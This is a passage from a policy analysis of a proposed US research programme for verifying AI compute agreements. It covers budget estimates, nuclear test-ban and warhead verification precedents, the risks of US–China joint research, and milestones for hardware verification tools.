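The Institute's early prizes would address only some of the remaining engineering problems. The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues also lists trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, ways to spot a model's weights disguised as ordinary data, and ways to show from the traffic between chips that a cluster did only what its operator declared. Longview offered money for enclosures, and Amodo's taps and memory wipes should help with trusted clusters and traffic analysis. It is harder to offer a prize for spotting disguised weights because no test can include every disguise.

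The RAND list also shows why the pilot data centre could matter more than any single invention. A team working only on taps might never notice that encryption on the chips makes the recorded traffic unreadable, but a team trying to run the whole system would discover it within days.

In September 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, scientists from China and Western countries called for several global funds for research on AI safety and verification, with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The verification methods would first let governments check what developers claim about their own tests. Later, they might let governments check each other's declarations of large training runs.

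The Venice statement set no budget in dollars but said that the funds should grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. If that spending were, for illustration, $200 billion a year, even 1% would provide $2 billion a year. The money would also have to pay for safety research, but it would still far exceed what verification researchers have now. Having several funds would make it harder for one government to control the results, but also harder to get everyone working towards the same data centre, which is what AIVEC is for.

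### A rough budget

The Institute gives prices for parts of its plan but no total for AIVEC. The table below is only an illustration of what three years of the programme might cost. It combines published figures with assumptions about the number of teams, their prizes and the number of researchers.

| Item | Basis | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testbed | "Tens of millions" for an ideal cluster | $20–50 million |
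| Cheating contest | Five teams with one to three racks each, at $3 million a rack, and $5–15 million in prizes | $20–60 million |
| Smaller prizes | ZPrize's payout of over $4 million | $4–10 million |
| Pilot data centre | A RAND estimate for a small, highly secure data centre | $37–50 million |
| Researchers | 150 more people at $300,000 to $500,000 a year each | $135–225 million |
| Total | | About $215–395 million |

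The Institute reports that RAND put the cost of a larger secure data centre at $277–345 million. Adding one would bring the total to roughly $490–740 million. RAND's estimate was for a building that protects models from theft, so it is only a stand-in for the cost of a verifiable one. The Institute warns that a site can't be both fully verifiable and as secure as possible, because some monitoring devices would give spies and disloyal employees another way in.

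By this estimate, even the maximum Longview offered would cover less than 5% of the programme's cost. The programme would cost about as much as three years of the budget that the Institute recommends for CAISI, which is at least $84 million a year and would also have to cover all the agency's other work. It would also cost several times the "tens of millions" that the most optimistic experts gave the UN Scientific Advisory Board, although their estimate covered only building checks into hardware.

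Researchers account for about 60% of the total cost, so donated chips would leave most of it in place. The assumed pay is low for people whom leading AI companies also want to hire. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, researchers alone would cost $450 million. The table also excludes the cost of equipping ordinary data centres once the research is finished, which would depend on the rule and the number of sites it covered.

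### What nuclear research delivered

Both the Institute and Amodo cite Project Vela, an American programme for detecting nuclear explosions, as a precedent. ARPA (now DARPA) began work on it in 1959, when nobody knew what a treaty's terms would be, although the Institute describes it as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 partial test ban.

Western and Soviet-bloc experts had concluded in 1958 that about 180 monitoring stations could detect violations of a test ban. New data from American explosions soon showed that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed. Vela therefore paid for research on seismology as well as for satellites and ground instruments to detect explosions in space. Federal spending on seismology rose roughly thirtyfold in two years.

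The first pair of satellites went into orbit in October 1963, about a week after the treaty took effect and some four years after the programme began. Detecting underground tests took much longer, and better seismology did not make the governments want to stop testing. The superpowers did not agree to limit the size of underground tests until 1974, and the 1996 treaty that would ban them altogether is still not in force.

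Vela's research on detecting nuclear tests also benefited other sciences. Its seismometers produced some of the best evidence that continents move, and its satellites first detected bursts of gamma rays from deep space. Verification research on AI could have similar side benefits. Cloud companies' customers would like proof that they are getting the model they pay for, and better protection against tampering could also make model weights harder to steal.

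In September 1979, one of the satellites recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion. A White House panel of scientists thought it probably was not, but many intelligence analysts disagreed, and no government has admitted to a test. The sensor worked as designed, but the United States still could not prove what had happened. AIVEC's planners would need a way to investigate alarms as well as devices that raise them.

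The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo also mentions, dealt with the narrower problem of measuring the power of underground nuclear tests. The 1974 agreement limited these tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had never ratified it and suspected that some Soviet tests were over the limit. American experts wanted to measure each explosion with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the wave's speed shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet experts preferred seismometers, which could work from far away.

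In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one in what is now Kazakhstan. The governments had agreed to hold the experiment only the previous December. After the experiment, they negotiated new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty took effect in December 1990. Private scientists had helped prepare the way in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put seismometers near the Soviet test site under a deal with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

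The experiment was quick because the equipment already existed and the two sides disagreed about a number that both could measure. An AI version might use two data centres, one in each country, with a few hundred ordinary chips and nothing secret on them. Chinese engineers would attach sensors to the American data centre, and American engineers to the Chinese one. Each host would write down a mixture of inference and training, seal the description in an envelope, and then run that mixture while the visitors tried to work out what it was. This would test whether the sensors work on foreign hardware and give both governments practice in letting the other's engineers into their data centres.

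Research on nuclear warheads is a less encouraging precedent. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the weapon's design. Scientists therefore developed "information barriers", in which a sealed computer analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. A trusted cluster that reports only "match" or "mismatch" uses the same idea and has the same problem, because both sides must trust the computer.

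The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. They built prototypes and drafted a legal agreement, but the governments never used either. Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, partly to find out whether a country with nuclear weapons could develop the equipment with a country that must not learn how to make those weapons. In 2016 American physicists demonstrated a method that compares objects without recording the secret measurement, though they tested it on metal cubes, not warheads.

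No treaty has yet used these methods to confirm that a state has dismantled its warheads. The main nuclear treaties have instead limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are easier to count. Governments never agreed to limit stored warheads, so they have not needed the more advanced tools, though inspectors used simpler radiation detectors to check compliance with the 1987 missile treaty. AI researchers could likewise develop an excellent way to check whether training data contain forbidden biology, only for it to go unused because negotiators agree only to count chips.

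### Working fast or working together

If the US government leads the research, other governments may trust the tools less. The Institute admits this and would ideally have several governments take part, or at least be able to see the research. But it concludes that the technology is needed so urgently that starting quickly probably matters more than foreign support.

Whether an American programme would be faster than a joint one depends on how likely China is to reject a finished American design. Suppose an American programme takes two years and a joint one takes three. If China rejects the American design, the two countries must spend another two years reworking it together. With a 40% chance of rejection, the American route takes 2.8 years on average, slightly less than the joint route. The average rises to 3.2 years if the chance is 60%, which makes the joint route faster. These numbers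 are invented, but China's complaint about the H20 suggests that the chance of rejection is not small, at least for anything inside a chip.

American engineers could get some of both by starting immediately and publishing their designs, so that Chinese engineers could try to break them or build their own versions. That would work well for taps and current sensors, which are simple and which either country could manufacture, but less well for security features in Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia may want to keep the details secret.

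The work could be done in a third country. The Institute wants an existing ten-member network of AI institutes, which includes Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, to develop common verification techniques with countries such as China. But in November 2026 six of the ten members signed or helped lead an American-backed declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to the list of signatories in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded by objecting to closed, exclusive groupings. Beijing might regard Canada, France or Kenya, which did not sign, as more neutral hosts than Britain or Singapore.

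### What joint research could give away

The same declaration shows why many American officials would hesitate to work with China at all. The signatories promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, which they take to include knowledge.

Joint research is riskier in some areas than in others. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They found that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. This is plausible for a better network tap, for example, because it does not make anyone's models more capable.

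The main exception is research on breaking hardware. A Chinese engineer who found a way to fake reports from an Nvidia chip would have found a flaw in a future verification system, but also a way around American export controls. An American who found a flaw in Huawei's chips could pass it to the National Security Agency. Neither government is likely to want its rival's engineers to look for flaws in chips that its own banks and armed forces use. The two countries could try to break jointly designed monitors together and have their own red teams test their national chips, but neither could be sure that the other had disclosed every flaw it found.

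If the two governments compare safety tests, as Bessent expected, they will need similar limits. Officials could explain how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, but withhold the prompts that get round its safeguards and the biological knowledge they use to test it. AI companies would be useful advisers on what to withhold, though they would have a commercial interest in disclosing little.

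American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together in the 1990s, exchanging ideas on arms control and on guarding nuclear material, and in 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment in Beijing. The exchanges ended soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. A joint AI project could end just as suddenly, even if nobody leaked anything through it. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that there will never be a good time for the two countries to negotiate on AI, but that 2026 is much better than 2024. If the opportunity is temporary, it would be sensible to start with work that remains useful to each side if cooperation ends, such as open designs and published test results.

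### Whether the research can finish in time

The budget above would pay for 150 new researchers for three years. Together with the 50 people already in the field, they could do 600 person-years of work in that time. The existing 50 would need 12 years to do it alone. If the field instead doubled in size every year, it would complete the same work in a little over three and a half years, or around the middle of 2030 if the growth began in January 2027.

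That would be too late if AI automates its own research by 2028, but it would leave about two years to install the equipment under METR's simple forecast of 2032. Extra people may speed up the work less than this arithmetic implies, because newcomers need training and a redesigned chip takes years to reach data centres however many engineers work on it. But AI systems that can automate AI research could presumably also help with verification research. Neither government should rely on tools whose code its engineers haven't examined, though, so human review might still limit how fast the final checks can be done.

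Parts of the programme can be useful before the whole is finished. Current sensors and network taps need no new AI chips, so a modest agreement could use them first and add more precise tools later. The milestones below would show whether the research is making progress.

| Milestone | A convincing result |
|---|---|
| Agreed targets | Washington and Beijing each name a few claims they would want to check |
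| Finding hidden training on several hundred chips | Inspectors catch 29 different attempts in a row and make few false accusations |
| A complete network tap | It fingerprints real traffic at 100 gigabits a second |
| Exact re-running on Chinese chips | Trusted machines reproduce the results of work done on Huawei's chips |
| A pilot data centre | It serves a leading model for months at a reasonable cost, and expert red teams fail to cheat it |
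| A joint measurement | American and Chinese engineers correctly identify what each other's test sites are doing |

Negative results would also be useful. If red teams could still hide training easily after several rounds of improvements, negotiators would know to give up on "inference only" rules and choose between switching chips off and letting inspectors see more. Companies that sell verification equipment would have little incentive to publish such results, which is a good reason to copy the terms of Lucid's testbed, where the red team can publish them.

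While engineers improve the sensors, the two governments could work out what they would need to agree on for a joint measurement, such as sites, visas and which equipment may cross the border. Their record so far suggests this could be slow. The channel for AI incidents that Bessent and He Lifeng discussed in September 2026 was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA. Senior officials were contacting each other directly instead.
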